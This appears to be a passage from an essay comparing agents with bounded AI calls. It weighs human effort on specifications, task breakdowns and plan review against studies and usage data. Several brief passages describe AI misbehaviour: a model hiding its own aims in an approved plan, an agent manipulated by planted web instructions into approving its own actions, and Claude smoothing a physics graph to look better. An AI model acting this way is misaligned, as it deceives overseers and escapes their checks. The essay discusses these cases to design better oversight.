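Unlike these agents, a bounded call can't look for what the notes leave out, so the developer has to predict what it will need and may not notice an omission. If the notes omit the library's folder convention, the model will still write code that saves the pictures, but in the wrong place. The developer can reduce this risk by first using a separate call to list the files and facts the job requires. That list would probably include the folder convention, but it might omit the licence, because nothing in the code refers to it.

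If a person had spent five minutes preparing each of Carlini's 2,000 sessions, the preparation would have taken 167 hours and cost about $10,000 at $60 an hour. Preparing bounded calls would take much longer, because a session contains many calls. With 30 calls per session and one minute of preparation per call, it would take 1,000 hours.

A script can do much of this work by adding the page of conventions to every prompt, attaching the files that a subtask depends on, and logging each failed test. The developer then has to supply only what the script can't find, such as the licence rule.

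A developer who remembers the project between calls also has an advantage over a system that keeps everything, because they can leave out abandoned drafts and wrong answers. The experiments suggest this is better for the model than a complete record. Once the project becomes too large to remember, or a colleague takes over, the people working on it need the same progress files and decision logs as an agent.

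Letting the model write those notes saves time but weakens the safety argument for bounded calls. A progress file written in one call and passed to every later call is a form of memory. If no person reads the file, a model could use it to carry a plan through the whole project, much as an agent could. Reading a 300-word note after each call takes the developer a minute or two, which adds up to around two to three hours over a hundred calls.

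## The human work of writing specifications

Even after pasting the right files into a call, a developer still has to state what the model should do. Suppose the next piece of the library's wish list is the function that saves a book to a member's list. The code is about fifteen lines long, and a model can write it in under a minute. A specification might read:

> Write the function that adds a book to a member's wish list. It receives a membership number and an edition number.
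>
> 1. Look up which book the edition belongs to, and save the book's number instead of the edition's.
> 2. If the book is already on the list, change nothing and report success.
> 3. Refuse if the member has closed the account, but not if unpaid fines have suspended it.
> 4. Reply in the format shown below, which the web page already expects.
> 5. Use the database connection in the attached file, and install nothing new.
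> 6. Keep book titles out of the server log.
> 7. The work is finished when the six attached tests pass.

Typing this takes two or three minutes. The wish list example allowed eight minutes for each specification, and the writer would spend most of the other five or six finding out what to type.

| Line | Where the developer got it | Could an agent find it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The *Middlemarch* bug | Yes, if it tests a book with two editions |
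| 2 | A choice about how the button should behave | It can choose, and make the page match |
| 3 | A conversation with the staff who handle loans | No |
| 4 | The code for the page | Yes |
| 5 | The library's existing code | Yes |
| 6 | A promise to members about privacy | Only if the promise is in a file it reads |
| 7 | Tests the developer wrote | It can write tests, but they may repeat its own misunderstandings |

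The specification is still incomplete. For example, it doesn't give the maximum length of the list the function has to handle, which matters to the teachers who save 2,000 books.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called knowledge that we can't put into words *tacit*. For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to explain how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which relates how sharply the cyclist turns to the bicycle's speed and angle of lean. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

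Little in the seven lines is tacit in this strong sense. A developer asked about suspended accounts can answer in one sentence, but may not think to mention them unprompted. Other knowledge, such as a sense of where a change belongs in a large program, is more like the cyclist's.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why they built it that way, and how to adapt the program to a new demand. Naur described a group that wrote a compiler and gave it to a second group, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Although the second group had the code, full documentation and personal advice, several of its main proposals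 ignored the compiler's existing facilities and added patches that would have spoiled its design. The first group saw the problem immediately and found simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. If so, a specification can pass on a few conclusions from the developer's theory, but the developer has to work out the relevant conclusions again for every piece.

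His argument is probably weaker for current models than for the programmers he described. A model can read a whole program in minutes, and agents now routinely fix bugs in code they have not worked on before. But his argument also gives a reason to prefer bounded calls. A developer who specifies and reads every piece maintains their theory of the program, while one who only reviews an agent's finished changes may gradually lose it and then write worse instructions.

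### Experienced developers on a stopwatch

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had a great deal of this kind of knowledge. They had worked on their own large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

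Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited and reviewed the output. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task, and waiting took about 4%, or roughly five minutes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of the prompting and reviewing produced nothing they kept.

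Becker and colleagues think unwritten knowledge contributed to the slowdown. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong place. Another knew that one odd-looking line had to stay because of older data, and found such knowledge "very hard to give as [context to the model]". The study also found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. AI could help a lot on unfamiliar work. One developer who was using Git hooks for the first time estimated that it had saved three hours.

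The trial doesn't isolate the effect of short calls on the developers' time, because they used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they were allowed to use AI, and its chat on 48%. It also leaves out some of the work of splitting, because METR asked the developers to break up any task that would take more than two hours and started timing only after they had done so.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the second trial's results unreliable, for reasons they give in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

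The true time saving is probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had left some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Agents also made working time harder to measure, since developers often did something else while an agent worked.

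In the later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task, which was to make a model-training script run faster in eight hours of active working time. People used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. A better model can therefore save a lot of human time on the same job, though this was only a pilot.

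### A physics paper in 102 tasks

In late December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only written prompts, and he kept unusually full records of the process. The aim was to correct a prediction about the debris from electron–positron collisions at a point where the usual approximations fail. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) reports that all the leading models failed when asked for the whole paper in one prompt. He therefore had models draft a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks and saved a summary of each to a file it could consult later.

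The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, but Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight over the whole project, or about half an hour per task. The project took 270 sessions and 110 drafts of the paper. He thinks the paper would have taken him three to five months working alone.

Claude's most serious mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. It had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. In two sentences, he told Claude that one part was wrong and that it should derive a new function from first principles. The correction could be that short because Schwartz, an expert, had already spent hours establishing that this was the problem.

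Schwartz caught other errors that a non-expert would probably have missed. Claude dropped one source of uncertainty from a graph because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Claude failed to identify which standard checks to run, although it could do each one in about five minutes once he named it.

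Writing instructions down didn't always help. When the paper used an unusual convention, Claude kept reverting to the textbook one, even after recording the paper's convention in its notes. A developer who adds a line to a specification still has to check that the model followed it.

Schwartz used Claude Code, which is an agent, so his hours don't measure how much human work short calls require. Short calls would probably have taken him longer, since he would also have had to pass files and results between them. But he also slowed the work by not letting himself edit files or paste in his own calculations. This is one expert's account, published by the company that makes Claude, and the model is now a year old. He had also chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and someone without that knowledge could have spent the same 55 hours and published the wrong formula.

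### Specifications for agents

Many developers who use agents now also write specifications. In *specification-driven development*, a developer and an agent agree on a written description of a change before the agent writes any code. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and the open-source OpenSpec provide templates for the description, the plan and the task list.

Most claims for spec-driven development come from companies that make the tools. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of 21 interviews, Reddit discussions and 266 active software projects. Most of the people in the interviews and discussions said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. They also said that the method moved time and effort from writing code to planning.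 One team found that it used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting and took about twice as long, and they couldn't show that the code was any better. These are people's own reports, and the researchers didn't measure hours.

In most cases an agent drafted the specification and the developer corrected it. Reading a draft helped some developers notice what they hadn't decided. But long drafts were tiring to read, and most users of the tools read them only partly or had another agent review them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

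Specifications and code also came to disagree in two ways. If a specification sets a login to expire after 30 minutes, the agent might build a 60-minute limit by mistake, or somebody might later change the limit to 60 on purpose and forget to update the document. A check can reveal the disagreement, but a person has to decide which version is right. The level of detail in specifications makes this problem worse. A model classified a sample of 1,000 documents from the 266 projects, and an estimated 78% included instructions about how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three-quarters of those named particular functions, files or similar details, which can change while the software's behaviour stays the same.

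Specifications can also be faulty from the start. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a method that resembles bounded calls in that each task goes to a fresh agent, which receives only the text of the task and a fixed paragraph listing the files it may change. Before this work begins, an AI reviewer checks the planning documents against a list of common defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, the first review found that 15 of 20 documents had a defect serious enough to block the work.

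That is a high rate for documents whose readers will see nothing else, though the AI reviewer may have raised some false alarms. The researchers studied their own projects and had no comparison group. They also kept requesting changes while the agents were working, and these requests were a main source of changes the plans hadn't declared. Agarwal and colleagues likewise heard in interviews that people keep working out what they want as they build it.

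Controlled evidence on these tools is scarce. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, in which 14 engineers used Spec Kit for four months. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added automatic steps that look up relevant facts in the existing code and check each document against it. Over 128 runs, these steps raised quality, as judged by a model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Automatic lookup therefore seems to help only slightly when an agent is already doing the work. It might help a bounded call more, since the call can't look anything up itself.

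### Vague requests and clarifying questions

A developer could also write a short request and let the model ask about anything missing. By default, models often guess instead, as Laban and Hayashi found when they gave models instructions one piece at a time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from real bug reports and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. The answers recovered much of the lost performance, but the models were poor at telling which reports were missing details.

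In *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the model writes several programs for the same request, and ordinary code runs them all on the same inputs. If the results differ, the request probably has more than one meaning, so the model asks the user to clarify. When people answered the questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems rose from 71% to 81%.

For the wish-list function, this test would probably show that the request needs a rule for suspended accounts, since some versions would reject them and others wouldn't. Like voting, it would miss the *Middlemarch* problem if every version saved the edition number.

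Questions save time if they are quick to answer. A failed call in the wish list example wastes 14 minutes of human work, so two minutes of answering questions are worth spending if they prevent a failure at least one time in seven. A model can ask questions in a bounded call as well as an agent can. It returns its questions and stops, and the developer adds the answers to the next call. But the model would have to ask about the format of the page's replies, which an agent could look up.

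Requests can also leave out what the model shouldn't do. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues, who gave an agent 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never went beyond the request when its instructions ended with a statement of what was in and out of bounds, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. An agent therefore needs explicit limits, which matter less for a bounded call because its answer changes nothing until somebody uses it.

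### How much of the labour comes from splitting

People who prefer bounded calls can reply that agents need specifications too. The popularity of Spec Kit supports this, as does Schwartz's failed attempt to produce a paper from one prompt. To delegate the wish list well, a person has to mention the rule on suspended accounts and the promise about privacy, whether the work goes to an agent, a bounded call or a new colleague.

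When a task is split, the specification for each piece must also describe the other pieces, such as the format the page requires and the location of the database connection. An agent can usually find these details in the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers often skipped the specification for small changes and just told the agent what to fix. Someone using a bounded call can also skip the formal specification, but still has to supply the relevant code.

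The invented figures for the wish list give a rough idea of the proportions:

| Human minutes per feature | Agent | Ten bounded calls | Added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the work | 15 | 80 | 65 |
| Checking the results | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Total | 40 | 140 | 100 |

Splitting accounts for about four-fifths of the time spent on specifications. The times in the agent's column may be too low, though, because skipping details at the start can mean more work at the end. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines records from 718 firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. With agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and a larger share of the changes needed revision. If reviewing the agent's work took an hour instead of 25 minutes, splitting would add 65 minutes in total instead of 100.

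Templates can reduce the extra work. Lines 5 and 6 of the specification belong on the page of conventions that a script can add to every call. If that page takes an hour to write and saves four minutes per call, it makes up for the hour after 15 calls, partway through the second feature. With the page written, a feature's ten calls need 100 minutes of human work instead of 140, which is still two and a half times what the agent needs. Even if specifications took no time at all, the hour of checking would exceed the agent's total. To close the gap, the developer would also need larger pieces or automatic checks.

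Somebody also has to keep the template up to date. Abdo and Brom cite another experiment, with 320 runs of two coding agents, in which an outdated instruction file contradicted the existing code. When no one had added a correction, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. An outdated convention in a shared template would likewise affect every call that used it, and a bounded call might not contain the code showing that the convention was outdated.

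Reusing specifications saves the most work on jobs that recur often, such as customs classification. On a project that nobody has done before, a template can include a heading for who may use the feature, but the developer still has to ask the staff about suspended accounts.

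## Whether a person or a model should write the breakdown

Before anyone can write a specification, somebody has to decide what the pieces are. The library's developer has done this so far, but a model could read the library's code and propose a list of pieces in under a minute. A person and a model can share the job in four main ways:

| Arrangement | With the wish list | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
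| A person writes the plan | The developer lists the pieces from memory | Nobody looks up how the library numbers its editions |
| A model drafts and a person edits | The developer adds the rule on suspended accounts to the model's list | An edit can spoil a step that was right |
| A model plans and a person approves | The developer reads the list and accepts it | The developer may miss what the list leaves out |
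| A model plans alone | A script turns the model's list into calls | Nobody mentions suspended accounts |

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, survey systems that divide a problem into smaller ones. They find that a person who writes the breakdown can add checks for mistakes that models tend to overlook, but the same breakdown is then used for every input. A model can fit the breakdown to each problem, though it may skip a necessary piece or add an irrelevant one. Many systems combine the two approaches, with a person writing the outline and a model dividing each part further.

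### Where people divide a task

People seem to divide tasks partly to make planning easier for themselves. Someone who has never walked from work to the post office may plan a route through a familiar café, even if that route is slightly longer. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In their theory, the best set of stopping points is the one with the lowest total when the length of the resulting routes is added to the time spent finding them.

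Knowing a good intermediate point can greatly reduce searching. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible routes. If the planner already knows a good halfway point, there are only 243 routes to that point and 243 from there to the end, or 486 to search.

To test the theory, the researchers had 806 people each learn one of 30 maps of eight places by travelling around it. During a trip, people could see only the connections from where they were. Afterwards they said which places they would use as subgoals on ten trips. Their choices fitted the theory better than rival theories in which people first divide a map into regions. A simple rule, picking the place that lies on the greatest number of shortest routes, fitted better still. People may use this rule as a shortcut to the same result. Those who chose subgoals more often also tended to take shorter routes, though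 the instructions had suggested that subgoals might help.

A map of eight places is much simpler than a software project, but the theory implies that the best place to divide a task depends on how the planner searches. In one of the simulations, a halfway point reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without passing that point. A breakdown that makes a project easier for a developer to think about may therefore do little to help the model that carries it out.

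Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *BOAD*, argue that this kind of mismatch often occurs in software engineering. Their method searches for useful roles automatically. A model writes descriptions of possible helper agents, such as one that locates faulty code. The system tries three helpers at a time on 12 bugs, and a model judges whether each one contributed. Over 20 rounds, the system returns to helpers that have done well while still trying new ones. The best two then work under a coordinating agent. The researchers compared this team with a single agent and with helpers whose roles people had designed, using the same 36-billion-parameter model throughout:

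| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified (500 bugs) | SWE-bench Live (300 newer bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Hand-designed helpers | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Helpers found by BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

The hand-designed helpers solved about 12 fewer bugs than the single agent on the first test and five more on the second. Both differences could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that human-designed roles lower performance. There is stronger evidence that automatic search finds better roles than people do, especially on the newer bugs.

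But the two sets of roles differed in how they were tested as well as in who wrote them. The hand-designed roles came from earlier systems, whereas BOAD chose its roles by testing them with the model that would use them. A person who could test and revise roles for 20 rounds might also have done better. Repeatedly rewriting the single agent's instructions, without adding helpers, raised its score on the newer bugs to 16.3%, a gain about half as large as BOAD's. Adding helpers didn't reliably improve the score, and a team of five scored only 13.7%.

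BOAD's helpers are also agents, and it designs their roles for use on many bugs. It doesn't show whether a model would write a better plan than the library's developer would for a feature built only once.

### Testing a breakdown against known answers

People can improve their own breakdowns by testing them. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) did this at Ought with questions about scientific papers in *Iterated Decomposition*. They began with two steps, finding the most relevant paragraph and answering the question from it. They ran these steps on papers for which they knew the answers, looked through the record of calls to find the step that had failed, and divided or rewrote it.

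One task was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. Accuracy on papers kept aside for testing rose from five out of 20 to 13 out of 20. Accuracy on another task, determining whether patients had kept to their treatment, rose from 53% to 70%. The team then used the breakdown from that task on questions about language-processing research, and accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. Part of that gain came from showing the model examples of good answers. Without them, accuracy was 55%.

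The developers' intuitions about the task were a poor guide to which steps would help. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, they copied how they read a paper themselves, first listing the groups of patients and then asking whether any looked like a placebo group. They also added a cruder step that asked the question about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but the records showed that almost all the improvement came from the cruder step. A simple search for words such as "placebo" was 94% accurate.

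The team could discover this because it had correct answers to check against. A developer building the wish list has no finished wish lists to check against, so an unhelpful step could stay in the plan unnoticed. The team also recruited no participants and did not compare its breakdowns with model-written ones, so the study shows only what one skilled team achieved with the models of 2022. Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over most of the work of writing and repairing breakdowns.

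### A warm-up problem in physics

A person who knows a subject can also contribute something that isn't part of the task, such as a warm-up problem. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation for how a rotating black hole responds to certain steady disturbances. Symmetries are changes that turn one solution into another. The model failed when given the problem with no preparation, but it quickly found the right answer after a warm-up on the same equation in flat space, with no black hole.

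The warm-up was an especially good choice. *Why there is no Love in black holes* (2025), an earlier physics paper, had already derived these symmetries, at first by a tedious computer calculation. It then showed that a change of coordinates turns the black-hole equation into exactly the flat-space one. Anyone who knew this result knew that the easier problem led to the harder one, much as whoever wrote Cybench's guiding questions knew where the weakness was.

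A physicist without the answer might still have tried the warm-up, since removing the hardest feature of a problem is a common way to start. But they would also have tried warm-ups that led nowhere, and the time spent on those would count as human work. We also can't tell how much the warm-up helped from one success after one failure, because a second direct attempt might have worked.

Warm-ups work with bounded calls because the physicist can ask for the flat-space solution in one call and paste it into the next. A plan that lists only the parts of the original problem would omit this step, whether a person or a model wrote it. A model could also propose warm-ups.

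### Editing a model's plan

Having a person edit a model's plan combines the model's speed with the person's knowledge of what they want, and people seem to like it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system that drafts a plan for a web task and waits for the user to change or accept it. Twelve people each used the system for an hour to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plans to add personal preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch.

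In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared editing an AI's breakdown of a task with ordinary chat. They gave 18 people with experience of data analysis in Python six tasks, two with each of three tools. The chat tool attempted the whole task and then took follow-up requests. The second tool showed its assumptions and code one step at a time. The third showed the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task in three phases. Users could edit everything the second and third tools showed them.

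The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that every tool failed without human help. For example, one task asked for the best-rated Nivea products, and the tools missed the company's sub-brands. Participants felt more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to check the results, but there was no significant difference in success or time taken. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished when an error remained. This happened 13 times with chat, ten with the three-phase tool and eight with the stepwise tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

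A larger experiment shows that editing can make a plan worse. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Half the plans were correct and half had faults. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant as it carried out each step, some could do both, and some could do neither:

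| What people could do | Average plan quality (out of 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Correct the steps | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The overall differences in success weren't statistically significant, but there was a small, statistically significant fall in plan quality, mainly because people changed plans that were already right. Editing did help with a currency exchange, where the plan had put two transactions into one step and the assistant would carry out only one, but success rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%. People had learned about the limit of one action per step in a short tutorial, so many may have missed the fault because they didn't understand the assistant well enough.

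Correcting the steps helped most with planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could intervene in that choice, success rose from 6% or less to more than 20%. This favours checking the output of each call over only editing the plan. Taking part in both planning and execution also took more mental effort, and neither changed how much people said they trusted the assistant.

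Mozannar's team reported a much larger gain in accuracy, but with simulated users. On 162 research questions, the system's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it could consult a second model that had a human-written plan for each question. This shows the value of a good plan, but it doesn't show how often a real user would have one. The second model also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

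All these plans came from models that are now old. As models improve, their drafts should contain fewer faults for people to fix, but an unnecessary edit can still do damage. Plans for longer projects are also harder to edit. Magentic-UI's plans typically had two steps on three of the four benchmarks, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that reviewing many steps may take too much effort. At one minute per task, a 102-task plan like the one for Schwartz's physics paper would take an hour and 42 minutes to review before any work began.

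### Whether a model's plan keeps the design bounded

A call that returns a plan is a bounded call. But if a script turns each line of the plan into a new call and nobody reads the plan, the model's output determines what happens next. The whole system is then an agent built from short calls, so letting a model plan alone doesn't fit a bounded design.

The case is less clear when a model writes the plan and a person approves it. One argument is that the person still makes the choice as long as the plan is readable. The plan has no effect until someone uses it, and the person can remove a step, ask for an alternative or reject it. In Drexler's proposal, for example, AI systems offer competing plans and people choose among them. Judging a plan can also take less skill than writing one. A developer who would never have thought to check the edition numbers can see at once why the plan needs that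 step.

The opposing argument is that approval becomes a formality when the person could not have written or judged the plan. Some results from He and colleagues support this. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% on average trusted a given plan, whether it was faulty or correct, so their trust gave almost no information about the plan's quality.

Suppose a share *q* of a model's plans are faulty, and a reviewer approves a share *a* of the faulty plans and a share *g* of the sound ones. The share of approved plans that are faulty is

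$$\frac{q\,a}{q\,a+(1-q)\,g}$$

If one plan in five is faulty and the reviewer approves 87% of both faulty and sound plans, one in five approved plans is still faulty. A reviewer who approves 20% of faulty plans and 90% of sound ones reduces that share to about 5%.

The library's developer would probably be closer to the second reviewer. People in the experiment were judging an unfamiliar assistant's plans with no real money at stake, and they couldn't stop a plan by saying they distrusted it. But a reviewer who knows more isn't always more careful. One Magentic-UI user admitted being "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them. Another noticed that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial website and decided to trust them anyway. Frequent requests for approval can also become tiresome, especially on long projects, where the plan may change many times. Several users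 disliked having to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change themselves.

The formula describes honest mistakes, but a model with aims of its own could write a plan that looks reasonable and still serves those aims. For example, the wish list plan might include a step that records every request in full, supposedly to make faults easier to trace. A developer who forgot the library's promise about privacy could approve it, and a later call would write the code as planned. The model would then have decided what the project did with members' reading habits, even though every call was bounded.

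Bounded calls still have one advantage over an agent with an approved plan, which is that they can only return text for somebody to inspect. Magentic-UI's agents sometimes did more within a step than the plan described. An agent may also be able to reach the approval system. When the researchers switched off Magentic-UI's safeguards and planted hostile instructions on a web page, they got the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. None of their attacks worked with the normal safeguards on.

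A team can test whether approval is a formality in its project. It could insert faults into half of a set of plans, then count how many faults the reviewer catches and how many sound plans the reviewer rejects. The reviewer could also write a rough outline before reading the model's version, which makes missing steps easier to notice and takes a minute or two for the wish list. If the reviewer can't write a rough outline, the team could bring in someone who can, or divide the project into parts that the reviewer understands.

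## What records of use show about step-by-step work

People who use AI at work choose how much to hand over at once, and AI companies keep records of what happens. These records cover far more work than any experiment could, and the tasks are real. Most of the published analysis comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring and uses its own model to read the transcripts.

### Nineteen hours in chat

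The figures most relevant to splitting come from *Economic primitives*, a January 2026 report in the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, which customers' own programs use to send requests to the model, all from one week in November 2025. According to a summary from Anthropic (2026), most of this use involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude read each transcript and estimated whether the task had succeeded, how long a person would have needed alone, and how long the person needed with Claude's help.

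| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Human time without AI, on average | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with AI, on average | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One instruction with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | about 3.5 hours |

For the last row, Anthropic grouped the records by type of occupational task and plotted each type's average success against its average human time. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Success fell much more slowly in chat, and the 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. METR's horizon for the same model, measured on a fixed set of software tasks, was about two hours.

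Anthropic suggests that Claude may handle longer tasks in chat than through the API because a conversation with several turns can break a complex task into smaller steps, and the user can correct course after each one. If this explained the whole difference, human steering would make the tasks Claude can handle more than five times as long.

### Reasons to doubt the nineteen hours

METR gives every model the same tasks, but Claude's users choose their own and tend to pick ones they expect to work. Suppose a model would succeed at half of the ten-hour tasks in people's jobs, and users recognise half of the tasks it would fail and don't bring them to it. The recorded success rate would then be two-thirds. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and adds that API customers probably pick tasks that suit automation while chat users pick tasks that benefit from iteration.

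Averaging by type of task can also make Claude appear to succeed at longer jobs than it has completed. If a type has nine half-hour jobs and one 45.5-hour job, its average length is five hours. If Claude finishes the nine short jobs and fails at the long one, the chart shows 90% success at five hours, though Claude completed only half-hour jobs.

The straight line is also a weak basis for an estimate as long as 19 hours. Chats replaced 3.1 hours of work on average and succeeded 67% of the time, so a line reaching 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If success fell by 1.5 points per hour instead, the line would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and at 0.7 points it would do so at about 27. A curve of the type METR uses, with the same success rate and slope at 3.1 hours, wouldn't reach 50% until about 350 hours. Errors in Claude's time estimates would also tend to flatten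 the line, making it reach 50% at a longer task length.

Claude's verdicts are also rough. Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's on a small set of chats and claims only that they point in the right direction. A transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards, so if someone built the library's wish list in chat and thanked Claude, the conversation would probably count as a success even though the *Middlemarch* bug was still there.

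The API figure has a different fault because each record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. When an agent builds the wish list, one record might contain only a request to open a file, and Claude could reasonably classify it as not having produced a wish list. Anthropic (2026) explains in *Learning curves*, the Index's March report, that its coding agent, Claude Code, divides work into small API calls, which the analysis labels as distinct tasks. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. The API records therefore contain a lot of work that a program had split up, so comparing them with chats doesn't compare whole tasks with divided ones.

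Even the 3.5 hours may be too high. The average API record had a human time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%, so a typical request was already close to 50%. The line probably gives a rare type of task as much weight as fixing software errors, which made up a tenth of API records. Weighting every record equally might give a figure much closer to METR's two hours.

The records do show that people bring Claude jobs that would take them hours, spend about 15 minutes on them in conversation, and end up with something that looks finished about two-thirds of the time. Steering may well contribute to that, but the records don't show how much. Comparing one-message chats with longer ones wouldn't measure its effect, because people often keep going when the answers are bad. A trial would have to limit a randomly chosen group of users to one message.

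Chats also differ from bounded calls because the model can read the earlier conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that this history lowers scores when a request arrives in pieces. However, their simulated users only revealed more of the request, while real users can also point out wrong answers.

The estimates of human time look very favourable to step-by-step work. At 15 minutes for every 3.1 hours replaced, a 40-hour project would take a person a little over three hours, compared with 16 hours in the earlier illustration of ten-minute calls. But a chat transcript doesn't show the time a person spent planning the project beforehand, or testing and merging the results afterwards. A 40-hour project would also need more coordination than a dozen separate chats.

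### Experienced users in chat

If working in steps helps, people might learn to do more of it. *Learning curves* used a sample from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' chats were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrowly defined kind of task, and about four after Anthropic also controlled for model, purpose and country.

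The experienced users went back and forth with Claude more. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give it an instruction. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that sophisticated users would delegate more, but it now says this evidence counts against that idea.

The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the back-and-forth caused the success. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before six months, and early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with. Going back and forth is also different from splitting a task, since someone can ask for an entire report in one message and then spend five more messages revising it.

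### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

How finely people divide a job seems to depend heavily on the tool they use. In the Index's June report (Anthropic, 2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Claude chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar.

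A model rated how much freedom people gave Claude, on a five-point scale, across all kinds of output. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet models. So the 13 rounds in chat are poor evidence that a blog post needs 13 steps. They may reflect how chat windows encourage people to work, or the habits of people who choose chat. The figures also don't show whether the posts were equally good.

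People aren't necessarily less involved when the model does more per turn. For work normally done in the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for work in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### How much people give a coding agent

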